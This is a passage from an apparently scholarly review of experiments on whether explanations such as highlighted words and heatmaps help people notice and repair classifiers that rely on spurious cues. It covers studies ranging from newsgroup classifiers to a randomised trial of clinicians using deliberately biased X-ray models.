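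As a simplified example, suppose there are four posts, every word in an explanation has a weight of 1, and the user has time for two posts. "Posting" appears in three explanations and has an importance of √3, or 1.73. "Host" appears in two (1.41), and each of the other words appears in one (1.00).

| Post | Words in its explanation | Gain if picked first | Gain after post A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Posting, Host | 3.15 | – |
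| B | Posting, Host | 3.15 | 0 |
| C | Posting, God | 2.73 | 1.00 |
| D | morality, evidence | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Posts A and B tie for first place. Once the method has picked A, B adds nothing, so it picks D next. The user sees the header words once and then something different. When people had to choose between two classifiers, the experimenters changed the rule slightly so that it alternated between the two classifiers' explanations.

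The method works only if inputs share parts, as texts share words. A super-pixel in one photograph has no counterpart in another, and Ribeiro and colleagues left the selection of images to future work.

### Looking at errors without explanations

Groce, Kulesza and colleagues (2014), in *You Are the Only Possible Oracle*, had already studied how ordinary users might test a classifier, using 20 Newsgroups among other data. Their interface showed messages with the classifier's labels and a pie chart of its confidence, and users marked each label right or wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the participants did not notice the serious problems in the newsgroup data even after looking at many mistakes, and conclude that examining raw data is not enough.

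The contrast with their own result is suggestive, but the two studies set different tasks. Groce and colleagues asked people to find wrong labels, so a header word that led to a correct label would not count as an error. Their users also worked fast. *Where Are My Intelligent Assistants Mistakes*, an earlier paper on the same interface, reports that users assessed an average of 117 messages in ten minutes, about one every five seconds.

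The way Groce and colleagues selected messages may have made the header words even harder to notice. Their most efficient method put the messages with the lowest confidence first. In automated tests on news stories, the classifier had mislabelled 63% of the messages this method chose, compared with only 3.5% of all messages. But a word that almost always goes with one label makes a classifier more confident, so a method that is good at finding errors would tend to put posts containing "Posting" near the end of the queue.

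### Planted words in film reviews

Header words look out of place in an argument about religion. Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested whether people can find cues that look perfectly normal. They planted three kinds in film reviews:

- **Adjectives.** Each positive review with a suitable noun phrase received one of six neutral adjectives.
- **First names.** One of six common first names replaced the names in positive reviews.
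- **Pronouns.** Male pronouns appeared only in positive reviews and female pronouns only in negative ones.

In the test reviews, the planted words no longer indicated the label. Nine graduate students in language processing and machine learning each did three tasks, each with a different kind of cue and explanation. In each task, they saw ten reviews that the classifier had mislabelled and tried to name the planted words and the label that went with them. They could also type in their own texts and see how the classifier labelled them.

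| Explanation | Planted words identified | Right label for the cue | Texts tried | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-point ranking | 3.7% | 100% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.6% | 100% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Hybrid (influence and gradient) | 47.0% | 94.5% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

The participants had experience with similar models, knew that the classifier had learned a spurious word, and saw only its mistakes. Despite these advantages, they identified fewer than half of the planted words even with the best explanation. Most of those who saw only the ranked training reviews gave up early.

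The order of the last two methods is uncertain because the study had nine people and paired explanations with cues at random, so one method may have been paired with easier cues more often. The hybrid's users also tried the most texts, so some of their advantage may come from experimenting longer, though useful hints could have encouraged them to continue.

The gap between these students and the crowd workers probably comes more from the words than from differences between the two groups. A reader can see at once that "posting" should not affect a decision about religion. But "he" or a neutral adjective is normal in a film review, so a highlight on it looks like noise in the explanation. The reader can identify it as a cue only by remembering that the same word was highlighted in other reviews.

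### Accuracy, truthful highlights and trust

A person who sees a senseless word highlighted cannot tell whether the classifier uses that word or the explanation is wrong. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, studied wrong explanations, using classifiers that detect offensive tweets. Their three classifiers were 97%, 76% and 3% accurate, the last because it was trained on reversed labels.

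Of 327 participants, 286 gave valid data. Each labelled 15 tweets alone, then labelled them again while seeing one classifier's answers. One group saw highlights on the four words that mattered most to the classifier, another saw highlights on four random words, and a third saw no highlights. In a strict check that the first group's highlights were truthful, the classifiers repeated their original answers for at least 97% of tweets when given only those four words, compared with 72 to 77% when given only four random words.

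The experimenters measured stated trust with a 19-item questionnaire. They also measured how often participants switched to the classifier's answer, as a share of the cases where the participant was initially right and the classifier was wrong.

| Classifier and measure | Truthful highlights | Random highlights | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% accurate, stated trust | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 97% accurate, switched to a wrong answer | 36% | 17% | 6% |
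| 76% accurate, stated trust | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 76% accurate, switched to a wrong answer | 12% | 13% | 11% |
| 3% accurate, stated trust | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3% accurate, switched to a wrong answer | 7% | 7% | 9% |

The classifier's accuracy affected participants' stated trust more than the highlights did, and no explanation raised trust. With the best classifier, which was 97% accurate, participants saw hardly any mistakes, and truthful and random highlights lowered their trust equally. With the middle classifier, they could see three or four mistakes in 15 tweets, and only the random highlights lowered trust. A developer would hope for this drop, because a classifier that really relied on irrelevant words would produce truthful highlights that look much like the random ones.

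That is discouraging for spurious cues, because a classifier that relies on one looks like the 97% classifier as long as users test it on data from the original source. The comparison is indirect, however, because none of the three classifiers had a known spurious cue.

In the questionnaire, people said they trusted the best classifier less when it came with truthful highlights, but they followed its wrong labels more often. The difference from the group without highlights is statistically significant but rests on few observations, since this classifier gave each participant only about one chance to follow a wrong label. With some 32 people per group, 36% is at most about 11 people and 6% about two. Papenmeier (2019) also notes in *Trust in automated decision making*, the master's thesis behind the paper, that by this measure people trusted the 97% classifier without highlights less than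 the one that was nearly always wrong. Papenmeier and colleagues call the measure ambiguous and say it needs validation.

They also conclude that a good explanation cannot trick people into trusting a bad classifier. This conclusion is justified only for a classifier as bad as theirs, which contradicted the labels participants had just given to tweets. Most people would reject such a classifier without needing an explanation.

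### Editing reviews to change the answer

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) tested people's understanding of a classifier by having them edit a hotel review to lower the classifier's confidence in its answer, instead of asking for their opinion. The classifiers labeled reviews as genuine or fake. People are right only about 60% of the time on this task, compared with 87.8% for a logistic regression on single words and 89.8% for BERT.

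The 173 participants each worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews in about 90 minutes. For each review, they guessed the classifier's answer and then had three minutes to edit the text while the classifier's prediction and confidence updated on the screen. Their edits had to preserve the account of the stay, so they could, for example, replace "My husband and I" with "We" but could not invent unfriendly staff. Highlights appeared only during training, and a test review followed every two training reviews so that people would not forget what they had learned.

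For BERT, some groups saw highlights from LIME or integrated gradients. Others saw highlights from a "student", a linear model that the experimenters trained to imitate BERT's answers on 13,700 further reviews. It agreed with BERT on 88.2% of them. The last group also saw the student's 20 strongest words for each class.

| Classifier and explanation | Answers guessed correctly | Flipped in training | Flipped in test | Loss of confidence in test (points) |
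|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, none | 53.1% | 8.2% | 15.0% | 5.9 |
| Logistic regression, word weights | 54.5% | 36.7% | 16.0% | 8.9 |
| BERT, none | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 |
| BERT, student's weights | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% | 14.9 |
| BERT, student's weights and word list | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% | 23.6 |

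No explanation significantly improved participants' guesses, which stayed close to chance. This negative result is strong because participants made an average of 7.5 edits per review and so saw the classifier's answers to about 225 different texts. An earlier text study by Hase and Bansal, which Arora and colleagues cite, also found that none of five explanation methods clearly helped people predict a classifier's answers.

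Differences between the groups appeared when participants edited reviews, but not when they guessed BERT's answers. After training with the student model's word list, participants flipped 31.6% of BERT's answers on new reviews, against 12.4% for those without explanations. Highlights from LIME and integrated gradients gave no lasting advantage, although participants did use them. With LIME, 67% of the first words participants replaced were among the most highlighted fifth of the review, the highest share for any method, but changing those words had less effect than changing the words other methods highlighted.

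The word list probably helped because it describes how the classifier treats words across all reviews. A highlight on "My" and "family" in one review might mean that the classifier associates mentions of companions with fake reviews, or it might apply only to that sentence. With the list, people can tell which is true without comparing 20 reviews from memory. They can also use the list on new reviews, and around one in five edits used a word from it.

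Even this group could not guess BERT's answers. Someone who knows several words that push a classifier towards "fake" can lower its confidence, but its prediction depends on the balance of all the words in the review. Colin and colleagues' participants had an easier task with huskies and wolves, because one visible feature almost entirely determined the classifier's answer.

Arora and colleagues did not examine whether the classifier relied on valid cues. Mentions of family, for example, might identify fake reviews in this collection but not those by other writers.

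### Tests before and after explanations

None of these experiments closely matches the wolf and husky study, in which the same people stated their trust before and after seeing explanations. *Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers* (2022) also tested people before and after, but measured how well they could spot fake hotel reviews themselves. Participants judged ten reviews unaided, learned from explanations in a tutorial, and then judged reviews again, some with explanations on the screen but without the classifier's answers. Their performance improved.

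Such an improvement is ambiguous when the classifier may rely on spurious cues. If it has learned a quirk of the collection, people will learn the same quirk from its explanations and score better on reviews from that collection. Only a test on reviews from another source could distinguish people who had learned to recognise fakes from those who had picked up the classifier's mistake.

*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) compared two kinds of explanation for a fake-review classifier, highlighted words and narratives written by a language model, in a study of 166 online shoppers. Each participant saw both kinds. The study can show which kind serves people better, but it had no condition without explanations, so it cannot show how either kind changes people's trust in the classifier.

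## Experiments in which people decide with help from a classifier that uses the wrong cue

In the experiments with dog breeds and newsgroup posts, the participants' main task was to judge the classifier. A doctor who consults a classifier about a breathless patient is trying to diagnose the patient, and assessing the classifier is at most a side task. In December 2023, a team led by Sarah Jabbour at the University of Michigan published a randomised trial in the medical journal JAMA that put 457 clinicians in that position. Some of the advice they received came from models that used the wrong cue.

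### The trial with 457 clinicians

The US Food and Drug Administration has called on developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The same group had earlier built a model that used pacemakers as a cue for heart failure, and *Combining chest X-rays and electronic health record (EHR) data using machine learning* (2021) similarly suggested that clinicians might recognise such a shortcut and discount the output.

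The participants in the JAMA trial were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. Each worked through nine cases of acute respiratory failure (sudden, severe trouble breathing). Each case included the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinician judged how likely each of three conditions was to be a cause: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). A patient could have several of them or none.

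The first two cases came without AI help, to measure the clinicians' baseline accuracy. In the next six, a model scored each condition from 0 to 100. The model was standard in three of these cases and deliberately biased in the other three. The ninth case came with the opinion of an imaginary colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see only the scores and 226 to see heatmaps as well.

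Each clinician met only one kind of bias. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, a copy of the trial's registration, lists the three kinds:

| Condition | When the biased model always gave a high score |
|---|---|
| Pneumonia | The patient was 80 or older |
| Heart failure | The patient had a body mass index of 30 or more |
| COPD | The researchers had applied a filter to the X-ray |

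The standard model still produced the scores for the other two conditions. Grad-CAM, the method that had helped people most with huskies and wolves, produced the heatmaps. BiotechHunter's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, another copy of the registration, explains that clinicians saw a heatmap only when a score was above 50, which included the high scores that the biased models produced.

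For pneumonia, the researchers trained a model to predict the patient's age and presented its output as a pneumonia score. Its heatmaps marked the collarbones, other chest bones and vertebrae instead of the lungs. Low density in these bones is a sign of age. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team thought such explanations were obvious and expected clinicians to notice the model was behaving incorrectly. The COPD bias was probably harder to recognise, because a filter, like a blur, has no single location for a heatmap to mark.

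| Model | Heatmaps | Change from the 73.0% baseline (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard | Yes | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased | No | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased | Yes | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Most of the loss without heatmaps was in specificity, the share of absent conditions that clinicians correctly rule out. Clinicians diagnosed conditions their patients did not have, the mistake that the biased models encouraged.

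The biased models did far more harm than the standard model did good. On these estimates, the gains and losses would roughly cancel out if a model without heatmaps were biased for one patient in five and sound for the rest. With heatmaps, they would cancel out if the model were biased for about one patient in three. Such an average would also hide that the harm falls on one group, such as patients over 80.

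### How much the heatmaps might have helped

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heatmaps lost 2.3 points less than clinicians who did not. The best estimate is therefore that heatmaps recovered a fifth of the 11.3-point loss. But the 95% interval for the difference runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a slightly larger loss to a recovery of nearly two-thirds.

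The trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The width of the interval implies a standard error of about 2.5 points. If heatmaps recovered half of the loss, a trial with that standard error would find a statistically significant difference only about 60% of the time. The interval is therefore too wide to support the JAMA paper's conclusion that the explanations did not mitigate the harm.

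The evidence is much stronger that heatmaps did not make the biased models safe to use. Clinicians using these models with heatmaps still did 9.1 points worse than they had unaided, and even the favourable end of that interval is a loss of 4.9 points. Clinicians also showed little sign of taking the heatmaps as a warning. A warning should have helped much more with the biased models than with the standard one, but the gains were 2.3 points with the biased models and 1.5 with the standard one, too close to tell apart.

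The baseline is less reliable than the comparison between the two groups because it comes from only two cases per clinician, and those cases always came first. Practice or fatigue could have affected the later cases, but it should have affected both groups equally.

A web survey also differs from a hospital ward. According to an editorial published with the trial and quoted in AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, time pressure would probably make such errors worse. But a clinician at the bedside can examine the patient again or order another test.

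### What other medical studies found

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. The studies were mostly small, with a median of 10 clinicians. They rated only 8 studies as having a low risk of bias, 13 as moderate and 31 as high. These ratings total 52, one more than the number of studies. They automatically rated any study with fewer than 10 clinicians as high risk.

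One of the eight low-risk studies tested 35 neurosurgeons, who graded brain tumours on 25 scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without help, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes the neurosurgeons made in response to the heatmaps were wrong.

The review nevertheless counts this experiment among the studies in which explanations improved decisions, and cites the whole rise from 82.5% to 88.5%, although the prediction alone accounts for 5.2 of those 6 points. If the reviewers treated other studies the same way, their tally of 23 positive results among 34 decision-making studies overstates what explanations contribute.

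Results were less favourable on safety, meaning whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Only six of the 51 studies tested this with a dedicated measure. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. The two studies that found a benefit came from the same research group and had 10 and 16 participants. Both used unusual designs that made people compare, one by presenting evidence for and against a diagnosis and the other by showing similar past cases.

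The review also describes a larger experiment that it left out of its count because people had drawn the explanations by hand. In 2,760 decisions by 92 radiologists, heatmaps did not reduce reliance on incorrect suggestions, with or without added numerical information. This agrees with the JAMA trial and suggests that skill in reading X-rays is not enough to prevent this reliance.

Ud Din and colleagues call this the largest experiment of its kind that their search found, and they say the field has no randomised controlled trials. They evidently missed the JAMA trial, which had about five times as many participants. Their recommendation of example-based explanations also has weaker support than it appears to, because it rests mainly on a study of 118 people who were not medical experts.

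In the JAMA trial, the model was wrong because of a known cue that the heatmaps displayed. In most of the other research, the model's errors had no particular cause, so those studies show how clinicians respond to wrong advice but provide little evidence about whether clinicians recognise a spurious cue.

Clinicians might fail to act on a misplaced heatmap because they barely look at it, cannot tell what it means, are swayed by the prediction, or are reassured by any additional information. Three recent experiments help test these reasons, but they used tables of data about people, so they do not directly show whether anyone would spot a cue in an image or a text.

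### Whether people look at the explanation

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) had intended to study how the presentation of explanations affects trust. Participants predicted whether a university student would drop out, using a table of grades, fees and family background. They made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. The analysis covers 283 people with 15 decisions each. Some saw no explanation, and the others saw the importance of each item as coloured highlights, a bar chart or text.

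To check whether participants were paying attention, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation that told them to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants who saw that explanation, 87% missed the instruction, although all of them had passed an ordinary attention test. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

Spillner and colleagues first suspected that many participants had not taken the task seriously, but those who decided quickly were no less accurate. Final choices made in under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took more than 20 seconds. Harder cases probably took longer, so this difference does not show that reading the explanation made people less accurate.

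Accuracy rose from 65.5% before the suggestion to 72.3% after it. Spillner and colleagues infer that people must have learned something useful from the suggestions and the explanations, even at a glance. But the rise is no evidence that the explanations helped, because the AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases (73%), so a participant who ignored every explanation and always accepted the suggestion would have done as well.

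The hidden instruction was in the easiest case, where every participant's first choice was correct and the AI agreed with it. People generally spent about 46% less time on their final choice when the AI agreed with them. This is a problem for detecting spurious cues, because a classifier that relies on one is usually right on data from its original source, and people will tend to skip the explanation of a correct answer even if it would have revealed the cue.

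Inattention is a less convincing reason for the result of the JAMA trial. A reader can miss a sentence in a block of text, but a glance is enough to see that a heatmap marks the spine. The biased models' predictions also often conflicted with the other evidence in the case, which should have encouraged a second look. But in an eye-tracking study that Ud Din and colleagues cite, physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe.

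### Whether people can tell what it means

According to the University of Michigan, Jabbour explained the result by saying that "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating". With the age-based model, the clinician has to notice that the heatmap marks bone, work out that the model is responding to something other than the lungs, and conclude that its pneumonia score is worthless. The heatmap directly supports only the first of these steps.

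The last step would be especially hard for a clinician who had never heard of spurious cues. AuntMinnie reports that 66.7% of the participants did not know that patients' characteristics could systematically bias AI models. In this respect they were more like the unwarned participants in the dog-breed study than the trained students in the wolf and husky study.

Clinicians may also misunderstand an explanation without realizing it. One of the low-risk studies in the review tested 27 eye specialists on six kinds of AI output and found that they often understood less than they thought. Asking clinicians what the model used is therefore a better test of their understanding than asking whether the explanation is clear.

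Clinicians in the JAMA trial may have misunderstood the explanations, but the accuracy figures don't show whether they did or whether they understood them and saw no problem. A clinician might have seen that the model was responding to the patient's age and thought this reasonable because pneumonia is common in old people. Some of the quality testers in the dog-breed study noticed the misplaced highlights and still recommended the classifier.

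### Whether the prediction itself sways people

Wrong predictions can worsen people's decisions even when no explanation is shown. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians which treatments they would give in cases of acute respiratory failure. For conditions that the AI model tended to get wrong, clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw the model's scores. With the scores, they chose more unnecessary treatments and missed more necessary ones.

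The experiment also tested hiding scores that were likely to be wrong. A second group of clinicians instead saw a message that the model deferred to them. Accuracy partly recovered, which is good evidence that the scores themselves had swayed people. However, these clinicians missed significantly more necessary treatments than they did without AI. They may have taken the missing score as a hint that the patient did not have the condition, although they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this.

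The researchers used the correct diagnoses to decide which scores to hide, and also hid a few correct scores to make the filter imperfect. A hospital does not have the correct diagnoses in advance, so it could not readily hide bad predictions this way. A filter based on the model's own confidence could easily fail, since a spurious cue tends to raise that confidence.

Biased advice can also make it harder for people to judge when to follow a system. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment in which 46 people used a tool that distinguished colds, influenza and dengue fever. One version of the tool was trained on data with too many dengue cases, and the other was not. With the unbalanced version, participants were worse at matching their reliance to the quality of the advice. That version favoured one diagnosis, as the models in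 the JAMA trial did, although an excess of dengue cases is not a spurious cue.

Clinicians do not always follow a model, however. In one study in the review by Ud Din and colleagues, 45 emergency physicians used an accurate COVID-19 classifier with Grad-CAM heatmaps on real patients but did not change their diagnoses. An AI's score may have more influence in a survey, where it is one of a few facts about an imaginary patient, than on a busy ward.

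The score's influence explains the JAMA result better than inattention does, because clinicians made the specific mistake that the biased scores encouraged. But it does not explain why an obviously misplaced heatmap failed to counteract the score, so the clinicians must also have overlooked the heatmap, misread it or given it too little weight.

### Whether more information reassures people

Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, tested whether accurate but irrelevant information makes people trust a bad model. Their model predicted that every Black male law graduate would fail the bar exam, the American licensing test for lawyers, and that every other graduate would pass. Since most candidates pass, the model was 93.7% accurate, slightly less than the 94.8% achieved by predicting that everyone passes.

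Each of 83 participants reviewed eight candidates and predicted their results. The first group saw each candidate's profile, the model's decision and a note about who had built the model. The second group also saw the model's accuracy statistics. The third group saw all of this plus charts comparing the candidate with others, and profiles of similar candidates with their actual results.

| Measure | Least information | Added accuracy figures | All information |
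|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model | 69.5%* | 69.5%* | 82.6% |
| Share of errors that came from following the model | 75.3%* | 75.3%* | 89.3% |
| Trust score | 16.8 | 20.1 | 25.3 |
| Rated fair across races (1 to 7) | 3.9 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

The asterisks mark averages for the first two groups combined. People who saw all the information agreed with the model more often and trusted it more than people who saw the least. In the group that saw the least, 12 of 28 people mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, a higher share than in either other group. Nobody correctly described how the model worked.

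The extra information was true, but the researchers had chosen it to conceal the fault. They left out how much each feature mattered and showed the real results of similar candidates instead of the model's predictions for them. The experiment therefore shows that irrelevant detail can reassure people when the cue is hidden, but it does not test whether they stay reassured when an explanation displays the cue, as the heatmaps in the JAMA trial did.

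The JAMA trial partly tests this reason. If heatmaps had mainly reassured clinicians, those who saw them should have followed the biased models more and lost more accuracy, but they lost slightly less. The interval is compatible with a small harmful effect of up to 2.7 points. However, clinicians lost 11 points without seeing any heatmaps, so reassurance cannot explain most of that loss.

People may trust a classifier more when its heatmap looks plausible. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* reports a study of only four radiologists. The heatmap alone did not significantly improve their accuracy, but most of them valued it as a check on the algorithm. They said they would revise their own decision if the algorithm was 70 to 80% certain and the heatmap looked plausible. A radiologist who did this could give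 up a correct diagnosis if the heatmap did not show what the algorithm had relied on.

More detailed explanations can also make decisions worse without raising trust. Ud Din and colleagues describe a breast-cancer study in which 28 clinicians received increasingly elaborate explanations. Their accuracy fell and they found the explanations harder to understand, but their trust did not change. The added detail seems to have confused the clinicians rather than reassured them.

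### Explanations designed to show bias

An explanation can also include a direct measure of the suspected bias. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with parole decisions. The 48 non-expert participants used prisoners' criminal records and personal details to decide whether to release them. Each participant made decisions alone, with an AI's recommendations, and with recommendations plus a visual display of the AI's ethnic bias, in varying order.

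To measure the participants' own bias, the researchers assigned the same criminal histories to male and female prisoners, and to Black and white prisoners. Criminal history therefore could not explain any systematic difference in parole decisions between these groups. The AI's recommendations were also balanced across the groups.

Participants showed significantly less sex and ethnic bias with the bias display than when they decided alone, and they also performed the task better. In the JAMA trial, by contrast, heatmaps made no clear difference, and in the law-exam experiment, more information made people less critical. The bias display may have worked better because users could read the bias directly from the display and had little to work out. The named concepts in the dog-breed study had a similar advantage.

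The evidence for the display itself is weaker than the headline result suggests. Daish and colleagues report only a marginal improvement in fairness when the display is added to the recommendations. The comparison with participants who decide alone cannot separate the effects of the display and the recommendations, because those participants have neither. Balanced recommendations may account for much of the headline result.

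The displays were also simulated. A random number generator set how biased the AI appeared, and the researchers showed high and low bias equally often. Participants therefore never had to resist a model that actually treated one ethnic group worse. A fairer decision could mean that the display reminded people to watch their own prejudices. That would be useful in a parole hearing but would not help a doctor whose model mistakes signs of old age for pneumonia.

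A bias display also requires someone to choose the attribute to measure in advance. Ethnicity is an obvious choice in parole decisions. For the JAMA trial's models, a display could have shown how much the pneumonia score rose with age, which a clinician would understand far more easily than a highlighted collarbone. But the developers would have had to suspect age first, and few developers would think to test for an image filter.

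## Repairing a classifier with what people see in its explanations

A developer can change a classifier, unlike a doctor, who can only set aside a score they distrust. Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people with no training in machine learning could help repair a classifier. They took the newsgroup classifier that relied on header words and asked crowd workers which words it should stop using.

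### Deleting words from the training data

Each worker saw ten posts, each with a ten-word explanation, and marked the words to remove. The experimenters deleted those words from the training data and trained a new classifier. The workers did not know that the experimenters would test it on web pages from outside the newsgroups.

The first round had 10 workers and produced 10 classifiers. Five new workers then cleaned each of these, producing 50 classifiers, and a third round produced 250. Three people contributed to each final classifier, spending 3.6 minutes each, or just under 11 minutes in total.

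The cleaning raised average accuracy on the outside web pages, and it worked better with posts chosen by submodular pick than with posts chosen at random. The paper shows the size of the gain only in a graph. For comparison, the experimenters' own manual cleaning had raised accuracy from 57.3% to 69.0%.

With submodular pick, the three workers on a path removed 200 words on average. At least half of the users chose 174 of these, and all of them chose 68. Ribeiro and colleagues take this agreement as a sign that the workers were converging on similar, correct classifiers. But the workers saw at most 300 different words (three rounds of ten posts, with ten words each), so they deleted at least two-thirds of what they saw, and people who delete that much will often agree by chance. A control that deleted highlighted words at random would have shown how much of the gain came from the workers'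 judgement.

Deletion is a complete repair for this kind of classifier because it treats each word as a separate feature and cannot use "Posting" once the word is gone from the data. But deletion also removes a word where it is relevant. A worker who deletes "Host" after seeing it in a header also deletes it from posts about communion bread. Deep networks are harder to repair this way because they build their own features out of the words, and people cannot simply delete one of those features.

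### FIND: switching off hidden features

Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, adapted the idea to networks. Their text classifier has 30 filters, each of which responds to certain phrases of two to four words. A final layer weighs the 30 responses and chooses a class. The repair has five steps:

1. Find the phrases in the training texts to which each filter responds most strongly.
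2. Draw these phrases as a word cloud, with larger type for stronger responses.
3. Ask ten crowd workers which class the word cloud is relevant to, with "it could be either" as an option.
4. Disable the filter if the majority answer differs from the class that the filter supports in the final layer.
5. Retrain the final layer on the original training data and leave the rest of the network unchanged.

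Step 4 puts a mask over the final layer:

p = softmax((W ⊙ Q)f + b)

Here f is the list of 30 responses, W holds the final layer's weights, b is a constant for each class, and softmax turns the totals into probabilities. Q starts as a table of ones with the same shape as W, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The software disables a filter by setting its column in Q to zero.

A first experiment tested whether people could judge filters from word clouds, and their ratings were informative. On restaurant reviews, disabling the ten filters that workers rated lowest raised the classifier's macro F1 from 0.732 to 0.743, while disabling the ten they rated highest lowered it to 0.676. (Macro F1 averages a score across the classes that accounts for both missed and false detections, and its best value is 1.)

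The next two tasks involved gender as a spurious cue. One classifier sorted biographies into surgeons and nurses, and the other detected abusive messages. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues measured the bias as a gap in error rates:

gap = |rate − rate for texts mentioning men| + |rate − rate for texts mentioning women|

They calculated it separately for false positives and false negatives.

| Task and gap | Original | After workers' votes | After a stricter rule |
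|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, false positives | 0.250 | 0.163 | 0.118 |
| Biographies, false negatives | 0.338 | 0.149 | 0.085 |
| Abusive messages, false positives | 0.232 | 0.303 | 0.205 |
| Abusive messages, false negatives | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.184 |

The votes disabled about 11 of the 30 filters on the biographies and reduced both gaps. On the abusive messages, they disabled 12 filters, but the bias grew. Many of the remaining filters responded to phrases such as "these girls are terrible", which are both abusive and about women, and which the workers had reasonably judged relevant to abuse. Retraining the final layer may then have given these filters more weight because fewer others were left.

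The last column gives the results after a single annotator disabled every filter whose main phrases contained a gendered word, relevant or not. This reduced all four gaps, but on the abusive messages it removed 18 filters and lowered macro F1 from 0.783 to 0.743. The annotator also knew which cue to look for, while the workers had relied on their ordinary sense of relevance, which was not enough to remove the cue.

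The newsgroup posts gave a better result. With the headers stripped, the classifier relied on posters' names, such as Keith and Schneider. The workers' votes disabled about 14 filters. Macro F1 fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on newsgroup posts and rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on the outside web pages. This is good evidence that untrained people can repair a neural network, at least when the network is small and they can read the cue.

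Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues collected votes on filters because correcting single predictions can make the classifier worse overall, a risk for which they cite a 2019 study by Wu and colleagues. A word cloud summarises what a filter does across the whole training set. The results on abusive messages show that this wider view does not guarantee a better classifier either. Collecting the votes also takes a lot of work, since 30 filters need 300 votes and the 768 features before BERT's final layer would need 7,680.

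### Turning corrections into training examples

Developers can also change the training data and leave the network's design alone. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) describes one such method, CAIPI. The classifier labels an example, LIME explains the label, and the user checks both. If the label is right but the explanation highlights something irrelevant, the user marks that part. CAIPI then adds copies of the example to the training data, with the marked part changed at random and the label kept the same.

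A classifier with two features shows why this works. Let the animal's shape be +1 for wolf-like and −1 for husky-like, and let the ground be +1 for snow and −1 for no snow. The classifier computes the score w₁ × shape + w₂ × ground and converts it into a probability of "wolf", 1/(1 + e^(−score)). If shape and ground always agree in the training data, weights of 1 and 3 give a wolf on snow a score of 4, which is a probability of 98.2%. Weights of 4 and 0 give the same result. The two classifiers therefore fit the training labels equally well, although only the first would call a husky on snow a wolf.

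Now a user marks the snow, and the software adds a copy of the wolf without snow. The first classifier gives this copy a score of −2, or an 11.9% chance of being a wolf, while the second still gives it a 98.2% chance. Further training will therefore push the weights towards those of the second classifier.

Teso and Kersting tested the altered copies on pictures of clothing with a small patch in one corner. The patch's shade indicated the class in the training data but was random in the test data. A network trained without the copies scored 48% on the test data. Adding one altered copy of each training picture raised the score to 82%, and adding more copies raised it above 85%.

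Software, not people, made these corrections. It changed the patch in every training picture, and in the other experiments a simulated user marked every irrelevant feature and no relevant ones. Even perfect corrections did not always work. On a toy problem with two equally good rules, they steered a classifier that favours a few features but had little effect on one that spreads its weight over many.

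The 17 students in this study only watched training sessions and said whether they thought the classifier had learned the correct rule. None of them used the explanations to repair it. Without explanations, 35% thought it had learned the rule. This rose to 65% when the explanations settled on the right pixels and fell to 12% when they did not. The explanations thus moved belief in the right direction in both cases.

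### Accepting or rejecting generated pictures

CAIPI requires a user who recognises the cue in a heatmap. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement with counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD). An image generator alters a picture as little as possible until the classifier changes its answer. A teacher then decides whether the altered picture really shows the other class.

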